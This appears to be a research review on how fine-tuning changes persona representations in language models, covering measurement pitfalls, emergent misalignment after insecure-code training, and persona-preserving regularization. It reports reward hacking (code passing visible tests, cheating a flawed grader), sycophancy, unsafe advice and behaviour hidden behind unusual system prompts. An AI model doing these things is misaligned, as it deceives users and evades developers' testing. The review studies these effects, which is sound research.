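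The low entropy came largely from a single token, the marker at the start of the text. Its hidden state becomes hundreds of times longer than those of the other tokens, so one direction accounts for nearly all of the hidden states' total squared length. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's perceptron output for this token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The apparent compression in the middle layers therefore wasn't evidence that the other tokens' hidden states had become alike.

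A persona vector that averages over all input tokens could include this marker. Nothing comes before the marker, so its hidden state is the same for every persona and makes their raw averages look more similar. If the prompts differ in length, the marker also has more weight in the shorter ones, which creates differences unrelated to persona. Averaging over only the answer tokens avoids both problems.

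Averages over answers have another drawback, because a fine-tuned model writes different words from the original. Liu and colleagues therefore run every version of a model on the same 12,000 prompts and reference answers. They analyze the prompt, the early part of the answer and the late part separately, since training might affect only some of these. Fixed answers may miss changes that appear only when a model generates its own, so Liu and colleagues use the model's own answers as a secondary test.

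### Number of personas and answers

A study with few personas will underestimate the number of directions. For P samples with Q entries each, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

where "measured" and "true" are participation ratios. It assumes vectors of similar length and large values of P, Q and the true ratio. Suppose the true ratio is 30 and the hidden states have 4,096 entries. A study of 275 personas would measure about 27, while one of 20 personas would measure about 12.

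The number of personas could also distort a comparison before and after fine-tuning. If a fine-tuned model declines to play some characters and the researcher discards those answers, the participation ratio may fall simply because fewer personas remain. Both measurements should use the same personas. Chun and colleagues also offer a corrected estimator, which leaves out the terms in which a sample is multiplied by itself.

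Noise has the opposite effect, making the participation ratio too high. A persona vector is an average over a limited number of answers, so it contains random error spread over many directions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for averages over contexts and finds that the scatter that causes this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs.

As a result, a smaller spread within personas can look like a loss of directions between them. Suppose the true eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, which give a ratio of 2. Noise that adds a total variance of 1 across 100 other directions raises the measured ratio to 2.7. If fine-tuning halves the variance of each persona's answers, the noise also halves and the measured ratio falls to about 2.3, although the true ratio is still 2.

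Both *Through the Looking Glass* and Chun and colleagues remove this noise with a second, independent measurement. For personas, a researcher could split each persona's answers, such as the pirate's, into two halves, average each half, and calculate the covariance between the two sets of averages. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they cancel out.

### Dominant directions

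A few entries of the hidden state can dominate a measurement. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four early transformers, including GPT-2 and BERT. In two late layers of XLNet, another of the four, a single entry out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random words.

They then set individual entries to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The entries that dominated the cosines did not dominate the predictions. When they standardized the hidden states, by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the cosines matched human judgments of word similarity more closely, and the apparent decline in the quality of later layers disappeared. Comparing personas without standardizing could show a similar false trend with depth.

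Directions with little variance can also carry important information. After Holmström and colleagues removed the two strongest directions from hidden states in Qwen3-8B, most of the information about a text's language remained. Persona information could also lie in low-variance directions, and losing it would then barely change the participation ratio.

### The control model

A difference between an original model and its fine-tuned version shows only that some part of the training had an effect. Suppose training on harmful advice lowers the participation ratio from 30 to 24, while training on the same amount of good advice lowers it to 25. Most of the drop then comes from fine-tuning in general, not the harmful content. If repeated runs with different random seeds vary by 2, the remaining difference of 1 could be due to chance.

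Liu and colleagues compare each specialized training stage with general instruction training on the same number of tokens. They also propose adding adapters that do nothing, which should leave every measure unchanged. They use three seeds for their main small-model experiments.

Claims that personas form distinct clusters also need a baseline. Abrahao grouped similar tokens with a clustering algorithm and found that the groups were far tighter than random groups. But random clouds of points with the same covariance produced 57 to 92% of that effect, because the algorithm finds tight groups in any cloud that is stretched along some directions.

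Errors in loading the models can also distort the measurement. In Abrahao's earlier work, eight supposed snapshots of Pythia-2.8B were all the final model, so the model appeared not to change at all during training. Failing to load a fine-tuned model could likewise produce a false finding of no compression.

### What a sound test reports

- The spread within personas, the distances between their averages and the participation ratio, at every layer before and after fine-tuning
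- The tokens in each average, and results on both fixed texts and the model's own answers
- The number of personas and answers, with the same personas in every model and a correction for noise and sample size
- Results with and without standardization or the strongest directions
- The spread of the cosines between personas, if the test concerns a simplex
- A benign fine-tune with the same method, settings and amount of data
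- Several training runs of both the tested and the benign fine-tune, with the variation between runs
- A check that the models have different weights and that the fine-tuning changed behaviour as intended

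## Does fine-tuning reduce the variety of persona representations?

Few researchers have measured persona representations before and after fine-tuning, and their results conflict. In one large model, the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions account for the differences between personas, fell after harmful training, mainly in the last layers. In several smaller models, it rose after every kind of training tested. The results may conflict largely because the teams measured different hidden states.

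### Where ordinary models separate personas

A loss of variety in the last layers matters only if models distinguish personas there to begin with. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that separate personas best in three chat models with 32 layers each, built on Llama 3, Granite and Mistral. They used 14 sets of statements about personality, ethics and politics, each with 300 statements that suited a persona and 300 that didn't. An extravert might say "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" but not "I am quiet and don't socialize much".

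The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of each statement and measured how far apart the two groups were at each layer. The gap was largest in the final third of the layers. In the Llama model, the distance between the centres of the agreeable and disagreeable statements grew from 0.40 at an early layer to 27.6 at the last.

Much of this 68-fold increase probably occurs because hidden states tend to get longer as each layer adds to them. Cintas and colleagues also computed the ratio of the dispersion between groups to the dispersion within them, which doesn't depend on length and rose from 341 to 3,265. Because the ratio uses squared distances, the gap between groups grew about threefold relative to the spread within each group.

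The models in this study only read the statements and didn't take on a persona, so the late separation might reflect what a text is about rather than who is speaking. In *Persona Subgraphs*, Murugan found that the features that distinguished each of eight personas in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B also clustered late, in layers 21 to 24.

Personas start to affect a model's answers well before that. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see how the answer changes. The early perceptron layers turned the words of a persona description into richer representations, which attention in the middle layers used to shape the answer. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* describes a similar sequence, in which the model detects cues about the requested character, combines them into a stable signal and turns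 that signal into words.

These findings fit together if persona information forms early, influences the answer from the middle layers onward, and becomes easiest to separate near the last layer. A loss of variety in the last few layers could then affect word choice more than the character's reasoning.

### A few directions carry most of the differences

If each persona were its own class and the model had fully collapsed, the persona vectors would form a simplex. Lu and colleagues' study of 275 characters can be used to check this. They analyzed the middle layer of three chat models with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the vectors vary along each. They separately averaged the answers in which a model fully became a character and those in which it still called itself an AI, so some characters have two vectors. Each model had between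 377 and 463 vectors in total.

Explaining 70% of the variance took far fewer components in the models than it would in a simplex of K vectors. A simplex would require 0.7(K−1) components because its variance is equal along K−1 directions.

| Model | Persona vectors | Components for 70% of the variance | Components a simplex would need | Highest possible participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
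| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 313 | 8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 324 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 264 | 39 |

The last column follows from the number of components. If k components carry a share s of the variance, their squared shares add up to at least s²/k, which is the value when all k are equally strong. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of all the squared shares, so

participation ratio ≤ k / s²

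With four components and a share of 0.7, this gives about 8. A simplex of 448 vectors would have a participation ratio of 447.

The paired vectors can't account for a difference this large. Even if the two vectors for each character were identical, a simplex of the characters would still need well over 100 components. Sampling noise can't account for it either, because it spreads variance over more directions and would raise the number of components.

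The personas seem to lie along a few shared scales. In all three models, the strongest component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, four to seven components explained 70% of the variance. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for more than 380 traits, based on a questionnaire in which volunteers rated fictional characters. Two components, for social warmth and intellectual competence, explained much of the variance.

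Thinner evidence from the last layer also suggests that personas are unevenly spaced, with some groups overlapping more than others. Cintas and colleagues searched the Llama model's last layer for the entries of the hidden state that best identified each persona. The five ethical outlooks they tested shared 719 of the 4,096 entries, while the four political outlooks shared only 386.

This is strong evidence against a simplex in the middle layers, where neural collapse makes no firm prediction, and weaker evidence against one at the end of the network. It doesn't show that fine-tuning reduced the number of directions, because the few shared scales could have come from pretraining.

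### Before and after assistant training

Lu and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. They fed the chat model's answers to the pretrained model, computed the pretrained model's persona vectors and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. Each character's vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across the two models.

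The result suggests that the main differences between characters already existed before assistant training. It is weaker evidence on whether that training brought the characters closer together. Cosines compare only directions, so the components would still have matched perfectly if training had halved the distance between every pair of characters. The similarities above 0.99 add little evidence, because raw persona vectors share so much that even those of different personas can be this similar.

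The shared answers are another limitation. If the chat model wrote "matey" as the pirate and "prescription" as the doctor, both models would represent the difference between these words, even if the pretrained model could not have produced the characters itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a pretrained model write its own text by describing a character named Alex, adding a hypothetical situation beginning "If Alex", and letting the model continue. Applying this format to hundreds of characters in both versions of Gemma would give a fairer comparison, especially if it included the distances between the characters' representations.

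### A drop after training on insecure code

Davi Bastos Costa and Renato Vicente tested the effect of harmful fine-tuning more directly in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-235B on code with security flaws, which can cause emergent misalignment, and another on secure code as a control. They trained each copy for one epoch with rank-32 LoRA.

They then gave all three versions of the model 1,000 short persona descriptions, such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". Each prompt told the model only to play the persona. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the prompt's final token after each of the model's 94 layers, which gave one vector per persona and layer.

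At the last layer, the participation ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original and about 3.5% lower in the control, so roughly 7 percentage points of the drop were specific to the insecure code. The gap between the two fine-tuned models averaged only 0.52 points over all 94 layers, and about 0.45 without the last layer. The effect therefore wasn't confined to the last layer, but it was small and uneven until near the end.

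The location fits the idea that compression grows with depth. The training setup fits the theory less well, because Costa and Vicente used no weight decay. In the small network that Tan and colleagues analyzed, weight decay removed the differences that weren't needed to minimize the loss.

The researchers also recomputed the result on 60 random subsets of 800 personas, which shows how much it depends on the choice of personas. But they trained each model only once for this comparison. Retraining a model with a different random seed might change the participation ratio by several percent, which would make the 7-point gap less meaningful.

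Both kinds of training also made the model's ordinary answers less coherent. On eight open-ended questions, GPT-4o rated the coherence of the original model at 98.8 out of 100, the control at 45.6 and the insecure-code model at 51.2. The control was slightly less coherent than the insecure-code model but kept more of its participation ratio, so general damage doesn't easily explain why the insecure-code model's ratio fell further. General damage could still explain part of the drop in both models.

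### A rise in smaller models

Other researchers found the opposite in informal experiments from the same year. They compared ordinary models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with versions that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, for example on insecure code or bad medical advice. They also included one control that stayed aligned and coherent and another that became incoherent but not misaligned.

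The researchers averaged hidden states over the answers that each model wrote in character, using 48 to 200 characters per model family. The participation ratio, effective rank and intrinsic dimension rose in every fine-tuned model, including the controls. The researchers describe their findings as suggestive because they had only three to five fine-tuned models per family.

Within each fine-tuned model, a shift shared across the persona vectors accounted for most of their change, and no persona moved against it. The personas didn't move equally, though, and an identical shift would have left the participation ratio unchanged. After the researchers subtracted the shared shift, one direction still accounted for 17 to 54% of the remaining movement, compared with 1 to 3% in a random baseline.

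Fine-tuning can raise or lower the participation ratio by moving some personas further than others. If the differences between personas have variances of 4, 1 and 1 along three directions, the participation ratio is 2. If fine-tuning then moves every persona along a fourth direction, and the distances moved have a variance of 1, the ratio rises to 2.6. If they have a variance of 16, most of the total variance lies along the new direction and the ratio falls to 1.8. The same kind of shift could therefore have caused a rise in the smaller models and a fall at the last layer of Qwen3-235B, though neither team tested this.

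Training can also bring personas together when that is its purpose. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) presents a method for editing unwanted personas out of a Llama model. For each of five personas, it compares 250 prompts that target the persona with 250 matched prompts. After the edit, the two groups' hidden states at the final prompt token were less separated. For the evil, impolite and apathetic personas, the targeted prompts moved toward the matched ones, which stayed roughly in place. For a persona that makes up facts, both groups moved in the same direction. These results come from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances.

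### Possible reasons for the conflict

The two comparisons of participation ratio differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Costa and Vicente | Informal experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-235B | Several, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-14B |
| Personas | 1,000 short descriptions | 48 to 200 characters per family |
| Hidden states | Final token of the prompt | Average over the model's own answers |
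| Depth | All 94 layers, with the clearest effect at the end | All layers, with the main comparisons at a depth of 0.7 |
| Participation ratio | Lower at the last layer | Higher in every fine-tuned model |

Noise could explain at least part of the rise, because random error in averaged answers raises the participation ratio. Costa and Vicente repeated the same question to the same persona and found that the standard deviation of the answers was about 2.5 times as large after fine-tuning on secure code and four times as large after fine-tuning on insecure code. If longer answers also become less consistent, persona vectors built from them will be noisier.

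In the earlier example, noise raised a participation ratio of 2 to 2.7. Doubling the variance of that noise would raise the measured ratio to 3.5 without any change in the personas. More noise would also explain the rise in the controls. Splitting each persona's answers into two halves would remove most of the error from noise, so the rise should largely disappear if noise is the cause.

Hidden states at the final prompt token don't have this problem, because the model hasn't yet sampled any words. But at the last layer, these states mainly determine the next token. Suppose the original model would begin the pirate's reply with "Ahoy" and the doctor's with "Hello", but the fine-tuned model begins both with "Sure". The two hidden states would become more alike at the last layer, even if the model still distinguished the personas in earlier layers and later answered differently.

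Training on code makes this more plausible. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on the same two sets of code, and both resulting versions answered most ordinary questions with code. They excluded this model from their main analysis. If Qwen3-235B acquired a milder form of the same tendency, its hidden states before the first word of a reply might vary less between personas. Measuring the participation ratio several words into a fixed answer would help distinguish this effect from a broader loss of persona information.

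The difference in depth may also exaggerate the conflict. Costa and Vicente's average gap of 0.52 points is between two fine-tuned models, so it doesn't measure how far either is from the original. Both could have had a higher participation ratio than the original in the middle layers, as in the smaller models, and still have differed little from each other. If so, the clearest disagreement would be only in the last few layers.

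Chance could more easily produce a small gap between two training runs than a rise in every model of a larger group. However, the models in that group came from the same original models and were measured the same way, so one bias could have affected them all. The number of personas probably doesn't explain why the results are in opposite directions, since each team used the same personas before and after training.

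Even without these problems, neither result would show whether personas had merged. The participation ratio stays the same if every distance between personas is halved. In the informal experiments, some groups of persona vectors appeared to spread out and others to contract, although the participation ratio rose in every group. A direct test of merging would compare the distance between persona averages with the spread within each persona.

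### More extreme and less stable answers

Costa and Vicente also measured how GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B behaved in character. Each model played 100 personas and rated its agreement with 30 statements about moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers asked for every rating ten times, with little randomness in the sampling.

The models chose extreme ratings much more often after insecure-code training. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated ratings also became less consistent. When they differed after secure-code training, they usually differed by one point, but after insecure-code training, about half to three quarters of the inconsistent ratings differed by two points or more. GPT-4o's ratings ranged over at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations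 of persona and statement after insecure-code training, compared with two after secure-code training and none before training.

After insecure-code training, the personas became cruder, but the spread between their average ratings grew in all four models, by 37 to 112%. If the personas had merged, their answers should have become more alike. The wider spread is compatible with a lower participation ratio, which falls when personas move apart along a direction that is already strong.

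The pattern also appeared on a second questionnaire, in which GPT-4o rated 44 statements about personality. The spread between personas rose by 88% after insecure-code training and by 1% after secure-code training. The spread rose by only 4 to 16% in two Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and several of these increases were small compared with their margins of error. Costa and Vicente used a lower learning rate for these models, which may have weakened the effects.

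A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain the results. None of the four main models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on 228 questions from the MMLU knowledge test. In another check, three versions of GPT-4o had to look up a number in a short table and reply with only that number, the same kind of response the questionnaire required. All three answered correctly 300 times out of 300.

A different explanation is that insecure code turns the model into a villain that distorts every other character it plays. To test this, Costa and Vicente had the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 models play eight cruel characters, such as a vengeful prison guard. These characters rated care and fairness low. The insecure-code models, answering as themselves, still rated both highly, and rated other values, such as authority and purity, higher than before fine-tuning. This is evidence against the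 models having become any of those eight villains, though a different character might match their answers better.

### Narrower answers after role-play training

Role-play training rewards a model for answering differently as different characters, so by the argument from neural collapse, it should keep personas apart. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found that it can instead make personas behave more alike. They wrote 1,144 personas from combinations of 26 attributes, such as age, occupation and political views, and had eight models answer a personality questionnaire as each persona. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

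They first measure coverage by drawing a small region around each person's set of answers and calculating the share of regions that contain at least one simulated persona. Their second measure is the intrinsic dimension of the answers. The third is the effective number of options used on the five-point scale, which is 5 if a model uses all the options equally and 1 if it always picks the same one.

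| Model | Coverage | Intrinsic dimension | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B, after role-play fine-tuning | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B, after role-play fine-tuning | 0.56 | 4.6 | 2.35 |
| HER-32B, after role-play fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 6.8 | 3.58 |
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 |

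All three measures fell after role-play fine-tuning in both families. Reinforcement learning seems to have added variety without making the answers more like people's, since HER-32B has a higher intrinsic dimension but lower coverage than CoSER-Qwen-32B. This comparison is less certain because Xiao and colleagues trained CoSER-Qwen-32B themselves to approximate an intermediate stage of HER-32B.

The narrowing depended on the task. On 131 moral scenarios, CoSER-Llama-8B used more of the scale than the model it was fine-tuned from, with an effective 4.27 options instead of 2.99. The intrinsic dimension of its answers also rose, from 41.8 to 45.3. This suggests that role-play training did not merge its personas throughout the model, because such merging should have made its moral judgments more uniform too.

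A more likely explanation is the way the model answers questionnaires. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option in 84% of its answers on the personality test. Its role-play training used material about literary characters, which may have taught it little about rating itself on a scale. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure hidden states, so their results can't show whether the model has merged its personas or still represents them separately but answers the same way for each.

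Their results also differ from those of Costa and Vicente. Both teams call what they found persona collapse, but the changes in behaviour are nearly opposite. Training on insecure code pushed answers to the ends of the scale and personas further apart, while role-play training of the Llama model pushed answers to the middle and reduced the differences between personas with high and low levels of a trait.

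### Changes in overall geometry during post-training

Ordinary post-training doesn't consistently compress hidden states. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model through three stages of post-training. They ran successive snapshots on ordinary web text and computed the effective rank of the last layer's hidden states at the last token.

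The effective rank rose steadily while the model learned to imitate example answers. It rose further during preference training on pairs of answers, which the researchers attribute to a loss that pushes the preferred and rejected answers apart. It then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

The fall came with less varied solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model was more likely after reinforcement learning than before to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more reliable at approaches it already used often, and less likely to try rarer ones that sometimes worked.

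Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report that effective rank falls at every stage of fine-tuning, including imitation of example answers. In one model family, it drops from 0.74 to 0.58 of its maximum over four stages, and the largest decreases, of 0.05 each, occur during mathematics and safety training. These numbers are weak evidence. The team mentions three random seeds for its main small models, but the tables have no error bars, and much of the paper describes how the analysis should work rather than what it found.

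The Tülu results are more solid, but they concern web text, and fine-tuning may affect persona differences differently. Lu and colleagues found that their persona components accounted for between 19 and 34% of the variation among ordinary chat answers, depending on the model. The rest probably came mostly from the content and grammar of the answers. Training on example answers could add many directions for new subjects and formats, and so raise the overall effective rank, while the representations of the pirate and the doctor moved closer together. Reinforcement learning could likewise remove directions unrelated to personas. To find out, researchers would need to run persona prompts through the same snapshots, which would separate the effects of the three stages for the first time.

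## Do other contexts and speaker roles move toward the default assistant?

The participation ratio can't show whether personas drift toward the default assistant, because it stays the same when all the distances between personas shrink by the same factor. To detect drift, researchers have to measure how far each persona or context lies from the default.

Zhao and colleagues took this measurement for the Persona Hierarchy Model, a theory about how far newly trained behaviour spreads. Developers often fine-tune a model with one fixed system prompt, and the new behaviour may then appear only with that prompt or with almost any prompt. According to the theory, the default persona influences behaviour in every context. Training in a context that resembles the default changes this shared persona, so the behaviour spreads, whereas training in a very different context mostly changes something specific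 to that context.

One of their experiments shows how the default can persist. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from 0 to 100%. When they added a system prompt telling the model to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26% of them, while the original model accepted none.

### Distance from the default and the spread of behaviour

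To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues taught models four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about mathematics, agreeing with users too readily, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each behaviour with each of 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models.

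They called a behaviour narrow if it stayed in its training context, and measured narrowness as the behaviour's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. For example, if a model mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under the training prompt and an average of 10% under the others, its narrowness would be 50 percentage points.

Before any fine-tuning, they also measured the distance between each context's persona vector and the default's, as 1 minus the cosine similarity. They averaged this over layers 11 to 19 of Qwen's 36 layers and layers 6 to 14 of Llama's 32. Behaviours tended to be narrower when the training context was further from the default. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47.

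These correlations don't show that distance controls the spread. The 15 prompts included personas such as an angel and a journalist, but also plain instructions and a string of random characters. The distance may measure how distinctive a prompt is, whether or not it describes a persona. Training could tie a behaviour to a distinctive prompt more easily simply because the prompt is easy to recognise.

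### Training one context to answer like the default

A stronger test is to change the distance and observe the effect. Zhao and colleagues gave the model 8,000 web texts under a system prompt that described a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", and trained it to reproduce the answers it would have given without a system prompt. This reduced the distance between the playful context and the default from 0.0221 to 0.0014, or from an angle of about 12 degrees to about 3.

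They then taught the model a new behaviour under the playful prompt and measured how narrow that behaviour was. For comparison, they trained the model on other characters' answers under the playful prompt, and on an amnesiac's answers as an unrelated character, "Echo".

| Training before the new behaviour | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: agreeing with users | Narrowness: reward hacking |
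|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful prompt, default's answers | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful prompt, amnesiac's answers | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful prompt, angel's answers | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful prompt, competitor's answers | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo prompt, amnesiac's answers | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

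After training on the default's answers, all three behaviours spread further, and reward hacking was as common under other prompts as under the playful one. The researchers chose the earlier training themselves, so this is evidence that it caused the wider spread. It is weaker evidence that the smaller distance was the cause, because the training also changed the model's answers. The unrelated Echo training left the distance almost unchanged, but narrowness fell by 9 points for agreeing with users and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking. Changes of that size may reflect extra training in general or chance.

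The drop in distance also fits the prediction that personas merge when the right answer doesn't depend on them. The model had to answer the same way with or without the playful prompt, and its hidden states in the two contexts became much more alike. Growth in a component that both vectors share could also reduce the distance, but that component would have had to become about four times as long, which seems unlikely after training on 8,000 texts. So the two contexts probably moved closer together.

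Irpan and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma 3 4B, perhaps because their model had to detect a misleading hint before disregarding it. A model can disregard a fixed playful prompt without detecting anything in the user's question, so it has less need to keep the two contexts distinct.

Contexts can also move toward the default when training doesn't use them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and the persona vectors of other contexts moved closer to the default. When they then trained the model to agree with users under one of the other prompts, the average narrowness was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training.

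The reductions were larger when both stages taught the same behaviour. For goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Part of this drop is to be expected, because the first stage alone led the model to mention goblins in 46% of its answers under other prompts.

These experiments are the clearest evidence so far that fine-tuning can bring contexts closer to the default. But they measured distances only in a band of middle layers, so they can't show whether the drift grows with depth. Their results also differ from those of the informal experiments on smaller models, in which most of the movement was a shift that the personas shared.

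### Which hidden states carry the behaviour

Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find where a fine-tuned model stores its new behaviour. They ran the fine-tuned model on a prompt and, at one layer, replaced the hidden states of certain tokens with those of the original model on the same prompt. If the behaviour became less common, the replaced hidden states had helped to produce it.

They patched two groups of tokens separately. The first was the system prompt and the markers that open the user's turn, and the second was the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every context.

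In Qwen3-4B, patching layers 11 to 19 had the largest effect. For example, one model had learned reward hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Patching its assistant markers at layer 16 reduced reward hacking from 72% to 46%. Patching layers 0 to 8 or 20 to 35 left the behaviour intact.

When the behaviour did not spread far, patching the system prompt tended to remove more of it than patching the assistant markers did, and the reverse tended to hold when it spread broadly. This fits the theory, because the assistant markers appear in every conversation, so a change in them could affect every context.

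Patching shows that these hidden states help cause the behaviour. But the link between their location and narrowness is only a correlation across fine-tuned models, and the researchers examined it for just two behaviours, goblins and reward hacking.

Hidden states could also still differ between contexts in later layers, even though patching those layers has little effect. Attention passes information from the prompt to the answer tokens at every layer. By layer 20, the answer tokens may already contain the information they need from the prompt, so replacing the prompt's hidden states after that would change little.

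### A penalty that confines new behaviour

If changes to the default persona make a behaviour spread, preventing those changes should confine it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with persona-preserving regularization, which adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = −log f(y | s, x) + KL( f₀(· | default, x) ‖ f(· | default, x) )

The first term trains the model f to give the desired answer y to question x under system prompt s. The second compares the model with its original version f₀ when neither has a system prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. The model can therefore learn the new behaviour under s, but is penalised if its default answers change.

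The researchers trained models under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Behaviours learned under this prompt normally spread widely. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the new behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 | 61.0 | 39.4 | 4.5 |
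| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 | 64.0 | 50.5 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 24.5 |

The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, yet the behaviour also became much rarer under prompts not used in training. This is good evidence that preserving the default's answers limits the spread. But the researchers didn't report the distances between the contexts' hidden states after this training, so the result doesn't show that they stayed further apart. The model might only have learned to treat the words "You are a helpful assistant" as a signal for the new behaviour.

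Confining a behaviour to certain prompts can also make it harder to find, because a developer who tests the model only under ordinary prompts could easily miss it. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on risky financial advice under unusual system prompts, such as one that gave a particular date. Without the penalty, 28 to 49% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned under other prompts. With the penalty, this fell to between 2 and 5%, but the rate under the training prompt was still about 60 to 69%.

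The penalty worked differently in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B was trained on coding problems with a flawed grader that accepted a test function the model wrote itself. Without the penalty, the model learned to cheat in 42 to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt, even when told not to. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% and kept most of its gain in accuracy.

Cheating disappeared under the training prompt too, so in this case the penalty prevented the behaviour instead of confining it to that prompt. The researchers suggest that the model rarely tried the cheat, which gave reinforcement learning little opportunity to reward it.

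### Training only some of the layers

Developers can also try to limit the spread by choosing which layers to train. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine. They measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other topics, such as home repairs.

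When they trained all the layers, the two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how quickly unsafe advice on the other topic increases as the model learns to give it on the training topic. For each pair of topics, roughly the same line fitted all five models. It was less reliable for models left out of the fit, where it typically explained about two thirds of the variation in unsafe advice.

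The researchers then trained only three neighbouring layers at a time. The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Suppose that 16% of a model's advice on home repairs is unsafe when half of its medical advice is. If the unsafe share of its medical advice rises to 84%, the share for home repairs rises to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one.

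Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three for all ten pairs of topics, and in 48 of 50 comparisons when each model was considered separately. The team didn't find the same effect for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). Whether they trained the first or last layers, the models were about as sycophantic on new topics as on the training topic. Agreeing with users may require little knowledge of the topic, which could make the habit easy to transfer from any layer.

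Any merging of personas may occur in layers other than the ones that were trained. A hidden state depends only on its own layer and those before it. If a developer trains only the last three layers of a 48-layer model, the first 45 produce exactly the same hidden states as before for any fixed text, so personas can merge only in the last three. If the developer trains only the first three layers, the hidden states can change at every depth.

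When fine-tuning can change every layer, the effects of early changes can accumulate in later hidden states, so a large change in late hidden states isn't evidence that the late weights changed most. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that the deepest layers diverged most from the pretrained model after full fine-tuning. In these layers, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical arrangements fell to between 0.25 and 0.49. The task concerned the roles of words within a sentence, such as who did something to whom, so the result is weak evidence about personas.

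Mukherjee and colleagues didn't measure the distances between personas, so they can't say whether unsafe advice spread because personas merged. Training the last few layers could merge personas only in those layers, and it spread unsafe advice less than training the first layers did. This makes it less likely that merging in the last few layers is the main cause of the spread.

In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the team added an "unsafe" direction to the hidden states at one layer without changing the weights. Adding it in the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, but the slope showed no clear trend with depth. The layer where a trait is easiest to elicit may therefore differ from the layers that developers should freeze to limit its spread.

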